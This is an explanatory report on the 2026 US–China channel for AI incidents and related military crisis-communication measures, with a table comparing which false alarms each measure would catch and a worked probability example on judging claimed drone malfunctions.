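On 25 September 2026, the White House announced a channel with China for AI incidents, and Beijing confirmed it the next day. The excerpts in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) do not define "incident". An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the term meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff the channel on each side.

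*China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue earlier that month as part of their trade talks. Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led it. If economic officials also run the channel, they would have to find a commander before they could stop a ship or explain what a drone was doing.

According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said in November that the US and Chinese governments were establishing a direct line to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. A Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. No public account of that meeting seems to have appeared by early December, so it is unclear whether it took place.

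Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI the next day, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content or timing. The two leaders and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, also agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

The U.S. and Chinese armed forces are working on a separate document. Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026) reports that in September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Officers met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication channels. Kommersant's *SCMP: США и Китай пытаются согласовать военный меморандум* (2026), a Russian summary of a Hong Kong newspaper report, attributes slow progress to disagreement between the Pentagon,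 the White House and the State Department over what the memorandum should cover. In early December, The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) still described progress as slow.

The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times, calls an AI hotline a possible step in the right direction. If AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, he says, it is unclear how one government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack. By December 2026 the two governments had agreed to create a channel for such a case, but had not said publicly who would answer or what they would have to disclose.

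### Which false alarms each measure would catch

| Measure | Would catch | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second approver and prepared correction | An alert that one person sends by mistake | An error that both people believe |
| Launch notification | A planned launch that looks like an attack | An accidental launch, or false data on a warning display |
| Hotline | An accident or doubtful signal that the other side can explain before leaders respond | A shot within seconds, or a call that nobody answers |
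| Incidents at Sea rules | A dangerous manoeuvre that looks like an attack | A radar contact where there is no ship |
| Similar rules for drones | A stray drone, or two drones reacting to each other | A hacked drone whose owner does not know what happened |
| Directive 3000.09 | A weapon that misidentifies targets in tests | A false report or recommendation that a person accepts |
| Political Declaration | Faults that a participating state finds and corrects | Faults in the systems of states that stay outside or ignore it |
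| Human control of nuclear weapons | A machine that would launch on a false warning | A leader who believes the warning |
| UN treaty on autonomous weapons | A wrong target chosen without human control | A wrong target that a person approves |
| US–Chinese AI channel | An AI agent's intrusion that looks like a state attack | A false alarm outside the agreed definition, or one neither side reports |

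### Objections to these measures

Critics object that nobody can verify promises about AI. Fujimoto and Benz contrast such promises with nuclear arms control, where inspectors could measure the neutrons a Soviet missile gave off to tell whether it was a banned type or a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. The objection is serious for promises of human control, since an outsider cannot see who or what makes a decision inside a command post. It matters much less for rules about speed, distance and advance notice, because the other side can observe whether a navy keeps them.

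Agreements and phone calls are also slow. A drone can fire in seconds, while Washington and Beijing could not finish a short memorandum in two months. A hotline won't stop the first shot, but it can still affect the decision to retaliate, which usually takes longer, as it did in Pakistan in 2022. Rules already written into a drone's software apply from the first second.

A state can falsely claim a malfunction with or without a formal procedure, though a procedure might make the claim sound more credible. The other side can still give more weight to what that state does next than to the claim.

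In a hypothetical example, a government thinks an attack by a rival's drone is equally likely to be deliberate or a malfunction. If 95% of rivals whose drone had malfunctioned would say so, and 90% of deliberate attackers would make the same claim, hearing it raises the probability of a malfunction only from 50% to 51%. If 90% of rivals whose drone had malfunctioned would withdraw their other drones, but only 10% of deliberate attackers would, seeing a withdrawal raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

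An attacker who needed only one strike could also withdraw its drones and lose little. The other side should then ask for compensation, the relevant part of the log or a joint inspection of the wreckage. It should also keep count of reported malfunctions, because a navy that reports a third one beside the same disputed reef is much less credible than a navy reporting its first.
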